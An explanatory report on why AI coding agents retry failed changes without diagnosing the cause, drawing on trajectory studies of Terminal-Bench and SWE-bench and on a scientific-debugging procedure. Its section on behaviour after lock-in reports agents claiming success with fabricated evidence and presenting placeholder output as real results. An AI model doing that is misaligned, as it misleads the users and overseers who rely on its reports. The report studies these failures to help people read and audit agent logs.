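# Why AI coding agents propose new approaches without diagnosing why the last one failed

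## What diagnosing a failure involves and what agents do instead

An AI coding agent is a language model (a program that generates text in response to text) with tools for reading files, editing code and running commands. It works on a task until it reports that the task is finished. Programmers use agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code to repair bugs, add features and set up software. When a change fails, the agent often makes another without trying to find out why the first one failed, and presents the new change as confidently as the first.

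### How a coding agent works

The model only generates text. A program around it, the scaffold (often called a "harness"), does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes Codex's cycle. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. If the model requests a call, the scaffold executes it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the prompt back. This can take hundreds of calls before the model returns a final message.

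A failed command and its error stay in the prompt for later calls, at least until the text nears the model's context limit and the scaffold replaces it with something shorter. But the loop doesn't require an explanation of the error before the next command. It also doesn't require evidence of a fix, so a message announcing that the bug is gone ends the loop even if the bug remains.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for the request "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The last step checks only whether the edit worked. Because no step checks the belief about the cause that led to the edit, an agent can repeat the sequence many times and leave that belief untested.

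Claude Code also writes each message, tool use and result to a file. Researchers call the full record of a run its trajectory and usually count it in steps, each made up of one piece of stated reasoning and one action. Trajectories are the main evidence about how agents respond to failure, and many of them come from two families of benchmarks. The first family began with *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which collected 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects on GitHub. An agent resolves one if its edit makes the associated tests pass, including at least one that failed before the original developers' fix. The family also includes a 300-task subset called Lite. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, lists later members such as SWE-bench Verified, which has more reliable tasks, and SWE-bench Pro, which has harder and longer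 ones.

Terminal-Bench covers work at a command line, such as compiling code, configuring systems or training models. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as a written instruction, a container (an isolated computer system to work in), a set of tests and a reference solution. Its developers have had to make Terminal-Bench harder as agents improved. Version 3.0 launched with 74 tasks, and the best models passed about 34% of them. One of those models passed about 84% of version 2.1.

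Both families score only the finished work, so an agent that guesses right on its fourth try gets the same score as one that understood the bug.

### Diagnosis as a procedure

A failed test or an error message is a symptom. Its root cause is the fault or mistaken assumption that produces it, and correcting that cause removes the symptom. An agent asked to repair a bug usually starts with the symptom alone. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026) says the user's report "may or may not hint at the cause", and distinguishes knowing where a program fails from knowing why. Its example is a small function that should return the middle one of three numbers. A statistical tool compares the lines that passing and failing tests execute, and ranks line 6 as the most suspicious. But a passing test executes line 6 too. At that line, *y* is the right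 answer when it equals *x*, as in the passing run, but not when it is smaller than *x*, as in the failing run, so an agent that has only the line number still has to guess what to change.

Zeller's *Scientific Debugging*, a textbook chapter for programmers, adapts the scientific method to finding a failure's cause without guessing. The programmer observes the failure, forms a hypothesis about its cause that fits the observations, uses it to make a prediction, and runs an experiment that could prove the prediction wrong. The programmer refines the hypothesis if the prediction holds and looks for another if it fails. The result is a theory that explains the earlier observations and predicts future ones, and Zeller uses the word "diagnosis" only for such a theory.

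Zeller's worked example is a program that should sort numbers. Given 11 and 14, it prints "0 11".

1. Zeller runs the program again on the same input and gets the same wrong output, so the failure is reproducible.
2. The first hypothesis is that the zero really is in the program's memory and does not come from the printing code. A debugger, which pauses a running program and displays its variables, confirms this.
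3. The next hypothesis is that the sorting function puts the zero there. If so, the data should still be sound when that function starts. They are not: the function receives 11, 14 and 0, with a stated size of 3. Zeller rejects the hypothesis.
4. Perhaps, then, the wrong size causes the failure. Zeller sets it to 2 by hand in the debugger, leaves the code alone, and the program prints "11 14".
5. The size comes from a variable that is always one larger than the count of numbers. Zeller predicts that subtracting one at that point will cure the failure, edits the line, and it does.

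The rejected hypothesis in step 3 did as much work as the confirmed ones. It cleared the sorting function, which is where a programmer in a hurry would probably have started editing. (A program that sorts badly has a bad sorting function, surely?)

Step 5 also shows that diagnosing before changing the code can include trial edits. Zeller's edit is an experiment because it followed a chain of observations and a prediction. Without those, a passing test proves much less. Suppose the programmer had made the program skip the first value when printing. The output would again be "11 14", and the test would pass. But the patch would fail whenever the stray third value was not the smallest, and it would not explain why a list of two numbers had three entries. Smytzek and colleagues warn of patches like this, which pass the immediate tests but leave the underlying fault in place.

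Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter for engineers who run large systems, recommends tests whose possible results rule one group of hypotheses in and another out. Say an application cannot reach its database, and the engineer suspects either a network failure or a database that refuses connections. A successful login with the application's own credentials refutes the second explanation. A reply to a ping, a minimal network signal, may refute the first. The ping can mislead, though, because a firewall might block it from the engineer's own computer while letting the application's traffic through. Restarting the application and watching it fail again refutes neither explanation, because both predict that result. The chapter also tells engineers to write down each idea, test and result so that nobody repeats a test whose result is already known.

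This process can run without a human at every step. *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023) describes AutoSD, a system in which a language model writes the hypothesis, the prediction and the experiment, which can be a debugger command or a script that modifies the code and runs it. Ordinary software tools carry out the experiment and return the result. The model then judges whether the result rejects the hypothesis. This arrangement matters because the observation comes from the program, so the model can't make it up.

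Zeller says simple bugs don't need the full procedure, and suggests ten minutes of informal debugging before a programmer starts writing down hypotheses.

### Four responses to a failed attempt

Suppose the database is again unreachable and an agent's program stops with a connection error. Before editing anything, the agent could diagnose the failure by logging in with the same credentials or by checking whether the server responds.

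The agent could also run the same command again, or make an edit that differs from the last one only in wording. This is occasionally reasonable, since some network failures pass by themselves, but if the error comes back, the agent has learned nothing about the cause.

Or the agent could switch to a new approach without diagnosing the failure, such as storing the data in a file instead of the database. That may work, but if the user needed the database, the agent has replaced the task with an easier one without finding out what was wrong.

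The remaining response is to keep repairing a wrongly identified cause. For example, an agent decides that the password is wrong when the actual problem is that its container has no network connection. It changes the password, then the account, then the configuration file that holds them both. This can look like diagnosis because the agent names a cause and keeps working on it, but it never runs a test that could have shown that the password was fine.

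In practice, there is no sharp line between switching approaches without a diagnosis and fixing the wrong cause. Suppose an agent gives up on the database and turns to an online storage service while the network is down. The code is new and the error message probably is too, but the new plan fails for the same reason as the old one, because both assume that the network works. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false premise" for an error in which an agent acts on an unverified assumption about its task or environment. One of the runs published in the paper shows how many apparently different attempts can rest on a single false premise.

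### The "sudo: not found" run

The run comes from a study of 1,794 Terminal-Bench trajectories. The task was to set up a shared directory at `/srv/shared`, with a user group named `research` and rules about who could use the contents. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ran in a minimal scaffold that only let it issue shell commands. On Linux, the administrator's account, root, can create directories almost anywhere. An ordinary user who needs that power for one command puts `sudo` in front of it, but `sudo` is itself a program that some machines don't have.

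In step 1 the agent reasoned that creating a directory in `/srv` requires root privileges, so it ran `sudo mkdir -p /srv/shared`. The command failed with `sudo: not found`, which means the machine has no program called `sudo`. The error doesn't show what the agent's account is allowed to do.

In step 2, the agent wrote that it did not seem to have sudo privileges. Zhao and colleagues mark this as the decisive error, the step that in hindsight determined that the run would fail. The agent then tried `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research` and got `sudo: not found` again.

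In step 3 it concluded that it lacked permission to create `/srv/shared`, and moved the whole project to `/tmp/srv/shared`. It still used `sudo` in the commands for creating the group and the users, and got the same message. In step 4 it said it was blocked in both `/srv` and `/tmp`. Over the next six steps it created the directory inside its home directory, set the group and owner, and applied the access rules. Finally it inspected those rules and found them all in place, but on `/root/srv/shared` instead of `/srv/shared`, where the task had asked for the directory.

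The agent assumed throughout that it lacked permission, but never tested whether it did. It tried `/srv`, then `/tmp`, then the home directory, and finished with a verification, which would look like adaptation to someone skimming the record. Its repeated `sudo` commands could not show whether it had permission, because on a machine without `sudo` the message is `sudo: not found` whatever privileges the account has.

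Step 2 accidentally included a good test of the agent's premise. In the shell, `&&` runs the second command only if the first one succeeds. The error about `sudo` therefore shows that the plain `mkdir` before it had worked, and that `/srv/shared` existed when the agent decided it could not create it. If permission had been the obstacle, `mkdir` would have failed with its own error and the shell would not have run `sudo`. The agent had combined two actions in one command and applied the single error message to both, so it took evidence against its premise as support for it.

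Running `id -u` or `whoami` after step 1 would have been enough to test the hypothesis that the agent lacked root privileges. `id -u` prints the user ID of the account running the commands, which is 0 only for root. The home directory under `/root` indicates that it would have printed 0. The agent could then have continued with its original plan and left out `sudo`.

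## How to recognise undiagnosed retries in an agent's record

The mistake in the "sudo: not found" run is easy to find because the agent wrote down its wrong inference in step 2. Most failed runs are longer and less explicit. A reader of a forty-step record will probably go straight to the last error message, which can come many steps after the mistake that caused it. Zhao and colleagues, who published the `sudo` run, developed a way to annotate such records and applied it to 1,184 failures.

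### Where the labelled runs come from

Zhao and colleagues collected runs from three closed models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) and four that anyone can download (DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2, Kimi K2 Instruct and Qwen3 Coder 480B). They ran each model in three scaffolds. MiniSWE is the minimal one from the `sudo` run, OpenHands offers many more tools, and Terminus 2 gives the model a live terminal session. Running all 21 combinations of model and scaffold on 240 Terminal-Bench tasks would have produced 5,040 runs, but 1,197 ended abnormally or never finished. To compare the systems on equal terms, they kept only the 89 tasks that all 21 combinations covered, and lost another 75 runs to failed executions. Of the remaining 1,794 runs, 610 passed the tests and 1,184 failed.

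Together these runs contain more than 63,000 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run and cited evidence for them. Two people then separately read each failed run, checked the evidence and decided every label, discussing any disagreements.

*CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives its annotators instructions that anyone can use to explain a failed run. The annotator starts from the failing test, finds the step that directly produced the bad result, and asks which earlier decision led to that step. The annotator then asks the same question about that decision, and continues back until the earlier steps contain no error that bears on the failure. The earliest decision in this chain is the decisive error.

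Some failures have an outside cause, such as a network timeout or a missing package. Li and colleagues count the failed step as the agent's error only if the agent could have avoided the problem, which the annotator checks by entering the container.

### Three marks on a failed run

Zhao and colleagues mark up to three steps in each failed run. The decisive error is the one that determined the failure. It need not be the first error, since agents correct many of their errors. Lock-in is the step after which the annotators saw no correct recovery, though Zhao and colleagues don't claim that recovery was impossible. The first visible sign is the earliest output that exposes the problem, and some runs never produce one.

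The fix window is the number of steps from the decisive error to lock-in, during which a correction would still have come in time. The observability lag is the number of steps from lock-in to the first visible sign, and it is negative if the sign appears before lock-in.

One of the published runs has an unusually long lag. GPT-5, working in Terminus 2, had to build a website inside a git repository and commit it. (Git is a program that records versions of files, and a repository is a directory it manages.) The decisive error came in step 2, when the agent ran `REPO_DIR=$(dirname "$(find . -name .git | head -1)"); cd "$REPO_DIR"`, which searches for the repository's hidden `.git` folder and moves to the directory that contains it. The terminal printed nothing. The agent took this to mean that the move had worked, but it was still in `/app`, where it had started, outside any repository.

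This command can fail without printing anything, so its empty output was not evidence of success. If `find` locates no `.git` folder, `dirname` receives an empty string and returns `.`, the current directory, and `cd .` then succeeds without changing directory. That is probably what happened. Running `pwd` in step 3 would have printed the current directory and shown whether `cd` had changed it.

In step 6 the agent ran two git commands to set up a branch and again got no output. This was more suspicious than the first time, because one of the commands, `git checkout -b`, normally prints a line whether it succeeds or fails. Zhao and colleagues place lock-in at this step because the agent never revisited its assumption about which directory it was in. The agent then wrote every page of the site into `/app` and saw no errors until step 23, when `git add -A` returned `fatal: not a git repository`.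 The fix window was four steps (2 to 6) and the observability lag was 17 (6 to 23).

Someone who started reading at step 23 would see a git problem. If the agent had responded by running `git init`, which turns the current directory into a new repository, the error would have disappeared, but the site would have been in a repository the task never mentioned. This would have looked like a competent fix, and a reader would have had to go back to step 2 to recognise it as an undiagnosed retry.

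### When and why runs go wrong

Failed runs had a median length of 27 steps, and the median decisive error came at step 7. Half of the failed runs had locked in by about step 12. Among those that showed any visible sign, the median first sign came at about step 16. An error message in a failed run is therefore often a poor guide to where the trouble began.

The median fix window was one step, not the five you get by subtracting 7 from 12, because the difference between two medians is not the median difference. About 39% of decisive errors became unrecoverable immediately, while 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps.

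The annotators also identified the cause of each decisive error. In 57.9% of failed runs, the agent misused available information. This included relying on a false premise (30.7% of failed runs), ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement (14.9%), misreading an output (4.4%), continuing despite evidence against its assumption (4.1%), and acting before making a basic check (3.7%). Lack of competence explained another 32.8% of the failures. The agent didn't know enough about the subject or the tool in 24.0%, and executed a reasonable plan badly in 8.8%. Obstacles in the environment caused most of the remaining 9.4%.

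Some of this information is available only if the agent checks for it. In the website run, the screen didn't show the current directory, so the agent would have had to run a command to learn it. Telling an agent to read its output more carefully may not help much with these errors if it never runs the check.

Misused information was the largest category in all 21 systems, ranging from 44% of failures for Qwen3 Coder in OpenHands to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4 in Terminus 2. These figures describe how runs first went wrong, which can happen before anything has visibly failed, so they don't measure how often an agent retries without a diagnosis. Measuring that requires looking at what the agent did afterwards.

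### What agents do after lock-in

Zhao and colleagues classified each failed run by the behaviour that took up most of its steps after lock-in. They also considered whether the agent recognised that something was wrong, and they counted all steps after lock-in as wasted.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | What the agent does | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
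|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up immediately | Stops or declares failure after little further work | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | Recognises that something is wrong and keeps trying repairs, but mistakes the cause | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Keeps repeating the same approach | Continues with essentially the same unsuccessful strategy | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Performs checks that cannot change the outcome | Runs tests or diagnostic commands too late to help | 28% | 15% | 9 |
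| Claims success by fabricating evidence | Reports a success backed by false evidence while the task remains unsolved | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Late checks are the most common behaviour, but they end fairly soon. Repairing the wrong problem wastes more steps, because each repair is plausible enough to justify another. This behaviour and repeating the same approach together account for 39% of failed runs and 68% of wasted steps.

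Neither of these figures is the rate of undiagnosed retries, because neither category is exactly "a new approach without diagnosis". An agent that repairs the wrong problem does have a diagnosis, though a wrong one, and an agent that repeats the same approach hasn't tried a new one. If an agent can't reach a database and stores the data in a file without giving a reason, an annotator might decide that the switch implies a belief about the database and put the run under wrong repairs. But if the agent then spent most of its remaining steps checking the file, the run would belong under late checks.

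The table also begins at lock-in and covers only failed runs, so it leaves out undiagnosed switches that came earlier or happened to work. The true rate could be higher or lower than 39%.

### How successful runs respond to errors

Zhao and colleagues found that agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Visible error signs appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). But in 92% of successful runs, the agent responded to at least one error sign before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% of failed runs.

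Part of this gap comes from how the researchers defined the period in which a response counts. In a failed run, a response counts only if it comes before lock-in, while a successful run never locks in, so a response at any point counts. The median lock-in comes about four steps before the median first visible sign, so some failed runs showed no sign until it was too late for a response to count.

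An agent can also respond to an error without diagnosing it. For example, an agent that replaces the database with a file has responded to the connection error, even if it never found the cause. The comparison is good evidence that agents which carry on without responding to errors tend to fail, but it doesn't show that the successful agents understood their errors.

Still, it agrees with what Li and colleagues found when they sorted the steps of each run by usefulness. Ineffective steps made up 22% of steps in solved runs and 40% in unsolved ones, while correct changes to the code or system made up 30% and 21%. Useful exploration was only slightly less common in unsolved runs, so the agents were still looking in sensible places but making less use of what they found.

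Successful recoveries were short, with a median of 5 steps against 12 for failed ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents should cap the effort they put into a recovery. The difference is weak evidence for a strict cap, because recoveries stop when they succeed, so failed ones would tend to run longer anyway. But if an agent is still repairing the same failure after five or six steps, a human reader has good reason to check its diagnosis.

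False claims of success are more common than the table suggests. Fabrication was the main behaviour in 15% of failed runs but occurred in 26% of them, often alongside other unproductive behaviour. In 84% of cases it began at or after lock-in, so Zhao and colleagues treat it as a response to failure rather than a cause. Li and colleagues similarly found that agents often presented placeholder output as a real result on tasks that none of their five models could solve. A confident final message after a troubled run is therefore very weak evidence that the agent found the cause.

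### How far to trust the labels

The annotators assigned all these labels in hindsight, knowing that each run had failed and looking for the step responsible. They agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of at least 0.94 for the three timestamps and a kappa of 0.83 for the causes (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But both annotators started from the same draft by Claude, which probably increased their agreement.

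Agreement is lower in other studies. Li and colleagues report 0.73 for the decisive step. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which covers systems of cooperating agents, annotators working independently reached 0.64 on a similar statistic. Some of the difference comes from the choice of statistic, since a weighted kappa gives partial credit for choosing a nearby step.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that a step caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished transcript. They propose restoring the run to the moment in question, changing only the suspected part of its history, and letting the same agent continue. For the website run, one could return to step 3, insert the output of `pwd`, and see whether the agent then found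 the repository.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) is a benchmark built around this kind of test. It uses simulated office work, such as refunds and product recalls, instead of programming. A model reads a failed run and picks one action to replace. The benchmark restores the state before that action, makes the replacement, and lets the original agent continue five times. It also runs a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action and continues five times from there. The score is the difference between the two success rates, so recoveries that would have happened anyway don't count towards it.

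On 62 failures, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. A single well-chosen action can therefore often make a failed run succeed, and anyone who can rerun the agent can test a suspected decisive error directly. Canale and Soulis point out that several steps may be equally good places to intervene, in which case the annotator partly chooses which one to call the decisive error.

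However, a restored run can diverge from the original if the saved state is incomplete. In one of Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiments, tools failed at random 20% of the time, and the saved state left out the position of the random number generator. As a result, restored copies diverged from the original in 20 of 24 cases. Copies of the same state always agreed with one another, so comparing them only with each other would not have revealed the problem.

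Some failures may not have been the agents' fault. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In one task, the tests required a database file to remain byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions didn't mention. After repairs, the pass rates of five tasks rose from at most 15% to more than 50%. Zhao and colleagues drew their 89 tasks from a larger pool, so the two sets may differ. But an annotator who looks for an agent's mistake in a run with faulty tests will probably find one.

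Zhao and colleagues excluded runs that timed out, which would include any where the agent kept retrying until time ran out. The omission could be large, since more than half of the failed trials timed out when Buchanan and colleagues tested agents on the repaired benchmark. Many of those agents were merely slow, because extra time let them solve more tasks. But the table may well understate how often agents get stuck in repeated repairs.

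#### Newer models

The study's seven models date from 2025 and had pass rates of 19% to 45%. By October 2026, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5.5 at about 88% in Terminus 2. The tasks differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but current agents fail less often on this kind of work.

Stronger models may also fail differently. In *CLI-Universe*, Hua, Yao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 choose the main fault in each failed Terminal-Bench 2 run by four strong models from early 2026. Inadequate checking before the agent finished accounted for 47% to 60% of failures, and repetition for only 0% to 7%. Repetition reached 23% in a much smaller model that they had trained. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to make checks that were too shallow, while GPT-5.3-Codex more often made no proper check at all. These labels were assigned by a model and measure something different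 from Zhao's table, but they suggest that a change followed by a weak test is a better thing to look for in a strong agent's logs than an obvious loop.

The step number of the decisive error won't carry over to longer runs. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), runs by newer models on SWE-bench Pro averaged 119.7 steps, so there is no reason to expect the decisive error at step 7.

#### Catching a failure while it happens

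A reader with the full record has an advantage over a supervisor watching a live run. Zhao and colleagues tested this by showing Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the beginnings of 600 runs, half of them failures, and asking whether each run had already locked in. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of failures when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements. Its median warning time was zero steps, and it flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in.

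The requirements helped most in detecting mistakes that look like normal work. Detection of false premises rose from 15% to 32%, and detection of ignored requirements rose from 3% to 22%. Detection of environment problems, which produce visible trouble whatever the task, barely changed (38% to 42%).

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, found even less useful evidence early in a run. They trained several predictors on 147,002 records of agents repairing software. At 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), about 88% of the active runs in their main collection had already executed a test. Yet given a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, the predictors scored the successful one higher only about half the time, no better than chance. The predictors had mostly learned which tasks were hard.

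A model that explains failures well isn't necessarily good at preventing them. In Canale and Soulis's benchmark, GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing finished runs but the worst of five at intervening in live ones. For now, the method works best for learning from finished runs.

### A checklist for reading one's own logs

1. **Get the full record, and keep the task's requirements next to it.** Claude Code's saved transcripts omit the text of the model's thinking. Potato's *coding agent annotation* guide, written for users of a labelling tool, reports 6,393 thinking blocks in 40 sessions, all of them empty. If the reasoning is missing, the agent may have made a diagnosis that the file doesn't contain, so judge it by its commands or capture the reasoning during the run. Remove private code and file paths before sharing a log.
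2. **Trace backwards from the final failure.** Ask which earlier decision led to each bad result until no relevant error remains. Mark the decisive error, lock-in and the first visible sign. Check that the tests themselves are fair.
3. **Look at what happened between each failure and the next change.** Did the agent name a cause? Did it run anything whose result could have proved that cause wrong? If it did neither, this is an undiagnosed retry. If it named a cause and never tested it, treat the diagnosis as a guess.
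4. **Write down what the old and new attempts both assume.** If the new attempt would fail for the same reason as the old one, the change of approach is superficial.
5. **Compare each output with what the command prints when it works.** Be wary of empty output, and of one error message after several commands joined together.
6. **Count the steps spent on the same failure.** After five or six, look for new evidence about the cause. More edits don't count.
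7. **Check the result independently.** Run the tests and open the files at the exact locations that the task specified.
8. **If the cause matters, rerun the agent from just before the suspected step.** Do it several times with that step corrected and several times with it unchanged.

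## How widespread the behaviour is among agents that repair real software

Zhao and colleagues followed failures step by step, but on command-line tasks written for a benchmark. Most research on agents that repair existing software uses SWE-bench, whose bugs come from real projects. None of the main studies reports how often agents retry without diagnosing the last failure. They count related problems, such as repeated commands, ignored results and wrong fixes in the right place, so their findings depend heavily on what each team chose to count.

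### What agents do with the result of a failed fix

Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) studied this behaviour most closely, in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*. They took 40 runs from each of three agents: RepairAgent, which worked on a collection of Java bugs, and AutoCodeRover and OpenHands, which worked on SWE-bench Lite. About a quarter of the runs succeeded. They split each run into thoughts (what the agent wrote before acting), actions and results. Then they labelled about 14,000 pairs of these by hand, checking, for instance, whether an action matched the thought before it and whether the next thought addressed the result.

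Each cell below gives the percentage of such pairs in successful runs, then in failed ones.

| Problem | RepairAgent | OpenHands | AutoCodeRover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action doesn't match the thought | 0.8 / 1.4 | 1.0 / 3.5 | 0 / 4.8 |
| Thought repeats the previous thought | 5.2 / 9.8 | 1.8 / 1.6 | 0 / 1.2 |
| Next thought ignores the result | 1.7 / 3.6 | 2.8 / 7.4 | 8.1 / 5.7 |
| Next thought misreads the result | 4.0 / 3.3 | 2.8 / 3.3 | 0 / 0 |
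| Next action ignores the result | 0.9 / 6.5 | 2.7 / 5.3 | 21.7 / 27.2 |
| Agent repeats the same action | 5.3 / 11.3 | 0.5 / 1.3 | 0 / 7.3 |

Failed runs look worse on most rows of the table, but most of the numbers are low. In OpenHands's failed runs, the agent ignored the previous result in only 7.4% of its thoughts. That figure would probably be higher if agents often retried without diagnosing the failure.

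Bouzenia and Pradel define coherence broadly, so an agent whose thoughts are coherent is not necessarily diagnosing its failures. One of their examples of a thought that follows logically from a result is an agent suggesting a new patch after seeing a failed test. An agent could do that ten times in a row without working out why any of the patches failed, and each pair of result and thought would count as coherent.

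The researchers noticed the behaviour while reading the runs. RepairAgent often wrote generic lines such as "The previous fix failed, I need to suggest a new one" without saying why the fix had failed, especially in runs that went on to fail. The researchers counted these lines as repeated thoughts. RepairAgent used GPT-3.5, which was already a weak model in 2025, and OpenHands repeated itself much less, so this repetitive form of the behaviour may have mostly disappeared with the older models. But the count would miss an agent that skips the diagnosis and words each new attempt differently.

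One RepairAgent run shows how a missing diagnosis can waste iterations. The agent said that its fix had worked and all the tests passed, then tried to refine the fix and submitted an empty edit by mistake. In the next iteration it wrote that the previous fixes had not worked, and it kept going until iteration 38, although it had had the correct patch at about iteration 6. Checking the last edit would probably have revealed that it was empty.

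A change of direction can also help. On one Django bug, OpenHands spent six iterations reading the same area of code and then switched to reproducing the problem. Bouzenia and Pradel count this as a useful divergence. Unlike an undiagnosed retry, the switch was a step towards gathering new evidence about the bug.

In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a category called "blind strategy switching" that matches the behaviour almost exactly. After a failed attempt, the agent drops its approach for an unrelated one and leaves behind fragments of fixes that may not be compatible. The paper also describes "non-progressive iteration", in which the agent keeps producing nearly the same patch with cosmetic differences, such as a renamed variable.

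These categories come from reading failed runs on 150 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The runs came from OpenHands, a simpler agent called Tools + Claude, and Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps. All three used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reading produced 342 labelled failures of 25 kinds.

Liu and colleagues don't report separate counts for blind switching or non-progressive iteration. They group both with other failures of testing and revision, such as misread test output and tests that the agent couldn't get to run. This group appeared in 49.1% of OpenHands's failed issues and 51.7% of Tools + Claude's, so blind switching must be rarer than that. For OpenHands, the group's share of failures rose from 27% on easy tasks to 64% on hard ones, and Liu and colleagues say blind switching was noticeable on the hardest tasks. That makes sense, since an agent whose first fix works never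 has to decide what to do next.

They attribute about 65% of failures to flawed reasoning, 25% to missing knowledge and 10% to trouble with the environment. Zhao and colleagues found a fairly similar pattern in terminal tasks, attributing far more failures to misused information than to lack of competence. The two teams studied different kinds of work and their categories don't match exactly, but both concluded that most failing agents had the information they needed or could have got it.

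### The right place and the wrong fix

Perhaps agents fail because they can't find the faulty code in a large project. For capable models on SWE-bench, this is mostly wrong.

Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, compared the files agents changed with the files the projects' developers changed to fix the same bugs. They studied OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus, which builds a map of the codebase. On SWE-bench Lite, 72% to 81% of failed runs had changed all the right files, compared with 59% to 67% on SWE-bench Verified.

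A file can be thousands of lines long, so this is a low bar, and meeting it is weak evidence that the agent understood the bug. In one issue that Majgaonkar and colleagues read closely, SymPy, a Python library for algebra, gave a wrong answer when dividing polynomials. OpenHands reproduced the error and attributed it to how the function `apart` handled symbols. Its attempted fixes produced new and increasingly unrelated error messages, and it added more code to deal with those. Its own tests eventually gave the expected output, but the patch failed the benchmark's test of the division function. Prometheus started from the same wrong idea and went through several rounds without reconsidering it. SWE-agent suspected the division itself and solved the issue.

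Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, measured this on a much larger scale. They collected 16,758 runs by seven models in three scaffolds and sorted the failures by how far the agent got. The three thresholds were opening at least half of the files that the developers' fix had changed, viewing at least half of the functions it had changed, and editing at least half of those functions. An agent that met all three and still failed had reached the right code but written a wrong patch.

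On SWE-bench Verified, such patches made up 60% to 69% of failures for each of the five stronger models, in both SWE-agent and OpenHands. For GPT-5 in SWE-agent, the figure was 68%, and only 7% of failures came from not finding the files. In the third scaffold, which gives agents only a command line, the pattern held for three of the five models.

The pattern doesn't hold on PolyBench Verified, which has tasks in Java, JavaScript, TypeScript and Python. The same five models in SWE-agent had both reached and edited the right functions in only 21% to 33% of their failures there. GPT-5 most often opened the right files but missed the relevant functions. So finding the code is still a large part of the problem outside SWE-bench's twelve Python projects.

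Kim's team and Majgaonkar's also disagree about how often successful agents change the right functions. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that only about 30% of successful patches on SWE-bench Verified changed all the right functions, while Kim and colleagues found that over 90% of successful runs changed at least four fifths of them. The models differ, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the two teams' programs probably identify functions in different ways. I trust the result about files more than any exact figure about functions.

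One of Kim's experiments comes closer to separating location from understanding. Whenever GPT-5 opened a file that the developers' fix had changed, the scaffold told it that the file was relevant. The share of tasks it resolved rose by 4.6 percentage points, from 66.0%. This is a real improvement, but about 29% of tasks still failed with the relevant files confirmed. (The message came only after the agent had opened a file, so it couldn't help an agent that never got there.)

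Failures to find the right code and failures to understand the bug can overlap, because an agent may edit the wrong place when it hasn't traced the cause. Liu and colleagues describe another SymPy bug, in which the program crashed when it tried to read the first item of an empty list. The agent went to the file named in the error message and changed the code there to accept an empty list. The fault was in a different file, which should never have passed on an empty list. By Kim's method this would look like a failure to find the right code, but the agent's mistake was to fix the symptom without tracing its cause.

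#### Twelve small bugs that no agent fixed

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) gives the clearest examples of agents that found the code but missed the cause. It analyses 9,374 runs by 19 agents, nearly all of which attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. There were 55 tasks that no agent solved, and these used 12.4% of all the computation. Twelve of them looked easy, because the developers had fixed each one by changing at most ten lines in a single file and the benchmark's annotators had estimated that a person would need less than an hour.

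Mehtiyev and Assunção read the best agent's run for each of the twelve failures. The agent found the right file every time and edited it in ten cases. They attribute ten of the failures to a fix at the wrong level of the program.

One bug was in Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On high-resolution screens, Matplotlib doubles a chart's dots per inch for display and keeps the original number separately. Each time a user saved and reloaded such a chart, its resolution doubled, from 200 to 400 and then to 800. The display doubling was intentional, but Matplotlib saved the doubled number instead of the original. The developers fixed this with three lines that restored the original before saving. The best agent identified that the number was doubling, but tried to prevent it by editing four files of display code.

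This agent had diagnosed the bug far enough to explain how the number grew, but it didn't identify which part of that process was wrong. It could have checked, for example, whether the display would still work if nothing doubled the number. Its patch passed its own tests, as the failed patches for the other small bugs generally did, so it had no failed attempt to investigate, and an instruction to diagnose after every failure wouldn't have helped.

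### Coherence collapse

Kim and colleagues examined the 914 SWE-agent failures on SWE-bench Verified in which the patch was in the right place but wrong. They compared each agent's successive edits with the developers' fix. In the largest group, 39.7% of these failures, the agent reached the right code and then abandoned or broke its own progress, which they call coherence collapse. This group makes up 22.6% of all the SWE-agent failures they classified, a much smaller share than the 60% to 69% above.

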